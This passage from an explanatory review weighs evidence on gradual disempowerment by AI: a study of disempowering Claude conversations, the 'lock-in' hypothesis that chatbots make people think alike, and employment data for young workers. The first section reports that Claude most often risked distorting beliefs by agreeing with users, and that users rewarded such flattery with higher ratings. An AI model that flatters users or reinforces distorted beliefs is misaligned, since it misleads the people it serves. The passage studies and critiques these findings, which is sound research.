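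These rates are less precise than they look. When the researchers compared Opus 4.5 with human raters, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's, but that is a lenient test when the scale has only four levels. Severe cases are rare, so small errors also matter a great deal. If the process wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the cases it counted as severe would be mistakes. The sample covers one company's products for one week, and two of the four authors worked at that company when the paper came out. The team did publish its classification prompts so that others can repeat the analysis.

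The data on trends and user ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The increase also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about cannot be the whole explanation. But the people leaving ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users have a reason to complain about bad code, and personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

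Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a thumbs up more often than average. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, but ratings were much lower when they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. This is the study's most important result for the wider debate. It supports the claim that existing systems reward some outcomes that are bad for people, because companies train their models on human preferences. It also makes Davidson's story about customers who prefer flattering AI more believable. By far the most common way that Claude risked distorting beliefs was by agreeing with what users already thought.

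Some of the high ratings have innocent explanations. A user whose partner is violent may be grateful for a blunt "you must leave", which could be classified as the AI making a value judgement for her. Users also rated whole conversations and never saw what a more careful assistant would have written.

The researchers tested the training process more directly with a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people will prefer and is then used to train the assistant. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were, so the model neither strongly encouraged them nor corrected the problem.

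None of this measures people's influence over society. The definition deliberately takes a person's circumstances as given, so a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values is situationally empowered, as is a worker who knows that no employer or government needs him. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without situational disempowerment. They suggest one possible connection, which the study did not test. If people working with AI outcompete people working alone, and the AI subtly changes what its users say and choose, important work may come to reflect human values less well before AI replaces anybody.

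### Whether chatbots make people think alike

At the first workshop, in Vancouver, Tianyi Qiu of Peking University presented work on a danger to whole populations. Language models learn from what people write and then influence what people think, so they may end up repeating people's opinions back to them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop would eventually fix false beliefs in place, and supported the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real use.

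In the mathematical model, one AI system advises *N* − 1 people who do not talk to one another. Each person collects noisy evidence about some quantity and tells the AI what he now believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, and each person treats this as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what he said himself. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Everyone's estimate approaches the truth if

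(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

If the product is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while fresh evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early opinions dominate permanently. With 100 users, trust weights of only 0.1 each are enough to reach the threshold. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users does not automatically meet the condition, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

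The theorem counts any belief that isn't exactly right as false, so it sounds more alarming than it is. For example, a group estimating the height of a 100-metre tower might settle permanently on 101 metres. The model gives a good reason to think people could stop learning from new evidence, but it does not imply that they would be badly wrong.

For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. The simulation covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read and summarised all their opinions. On every topic the group converged, usually near one end of the range of opinion. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began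 in two opposing camps and were almost identical after 200 rounds.

The simulation is weak evidence about real people, because each simulated person was instructed to consult the authority and how much to trust it, and none received new facts. Real people also argue with friends, read the news and ignore advice. The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement under favourable conditions, which there was already reason to expect from the mathematics.

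The usage data are more informative. Over about a year, a website that gave access to versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 collected 837,989 conversations between the models and 167,062 people. After removing about 98,000 that looked automated, the researchers extracted more than five million concepts from the rest and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad categories near the root. Their main measure of diversity depends on how far towards the root one has to go to find a category containing two randomly chosen concepts. Lent and Ramadan might share the category "religious fasting", while Lent and income tax might share only the root. The measure is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

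The researchers focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They asked whether users' messages became less diverse over time, and whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a newer version of a model. A sudden turn on the date of a switch would suggest that the new version affected diversity, because most other influences change gradually.

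| Test, using the main measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall trend among GPT-4 users | Diversity fell |
| Overall trend among GPT-3.5 users | Diversity rose |
| Change in trend at three model updates | Downwards each time |
| Effect of updates on the most active 1% of users, allowing for other differences | Downwards, but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07) |

The results are mixed. Diversity rose among GPT-3.5 users, which counts against the idea that chatbots generally make people think alike. The changes in trend when the models were updated fit the hypothesis better, but an update can also change what people use a chatbot for. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops in diversity occurred. They suggest that AI companies could run randomised experiments, which would give much stronger evidence.

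People's messages to a chatbot are also a poor guide to their beliefs, since someone who asks only about tax law may have strong opinions about religion. Even if the hypothesis is right, it concerns a feedback loop that includes people, while Kulveit and colleagues are ultimately worried about a culture that could develop without people. A population can also agree about nearly everything and still control its government. The study therefore bears on whether AI can shape and preserve beliefs, one part of the argument about culture, but provides little evidence about who would hold power.

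### Jobs for young workers

The evidence on jobs is much better, and it bears on whether the economy is starting to rely less on human labour. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could help with or do.

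They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group of occupations it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

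Total employment in the age group was only about 2% below its November 2022 level, so the 19% figure does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. A graduate who becomes a nurse because she cannot find work as a programmer widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in programming and raising it in nursing. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Base pay had hardly changed.

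*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) does not claim that AI caused the gap. It reports that the gap shrinks after accounting for education, that some of the differences began before generative AI, and that the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when technology firms and computer occupations are left out. AI seems likely to explain some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

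By contrast, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among US graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without a degree. They used the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August, when many new graduates look for work and unemployment among young graduates is usually nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. When they also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one, the rate was nearly two points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

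Both findings could be true. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer but works in a café isn't counted in the exposed occupations, but she isn't counted as unemployed either. Household surveys also include far fewer young graduates than payroll records do, so a modest effect could go undetected.

French evidence lies between the two. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. AI's overall effect on employment is still uncertain, according to the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026).

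The hiring results fit a prediction in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms will stop investing in human skills before machines can fully replace them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from books and written procedures, and grew among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. People get that practice in junior jobs, so less hiring now could mean fewer experts later. The data cannot yet show whether this is happening. Firms may instead be waiting to see what AI can do before they hire again.

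The data also don't show anyone losing political influence. A young programmer without a job can still vote. The share of a government's revenue that comes from people's work is more relevant to the argument about the state. In the 2024 financial year, individual income and payroll taxes made up about 84% of US federal revenue. This overstates the share that comes from work, since income tax also covers dividends and capital gains, but it suggests that the American government is still very far from being a rentier state. A fall in the share would be an ambiguous warning, since Congress might have decided to tax companies more and wages less, which many workers would welcome.
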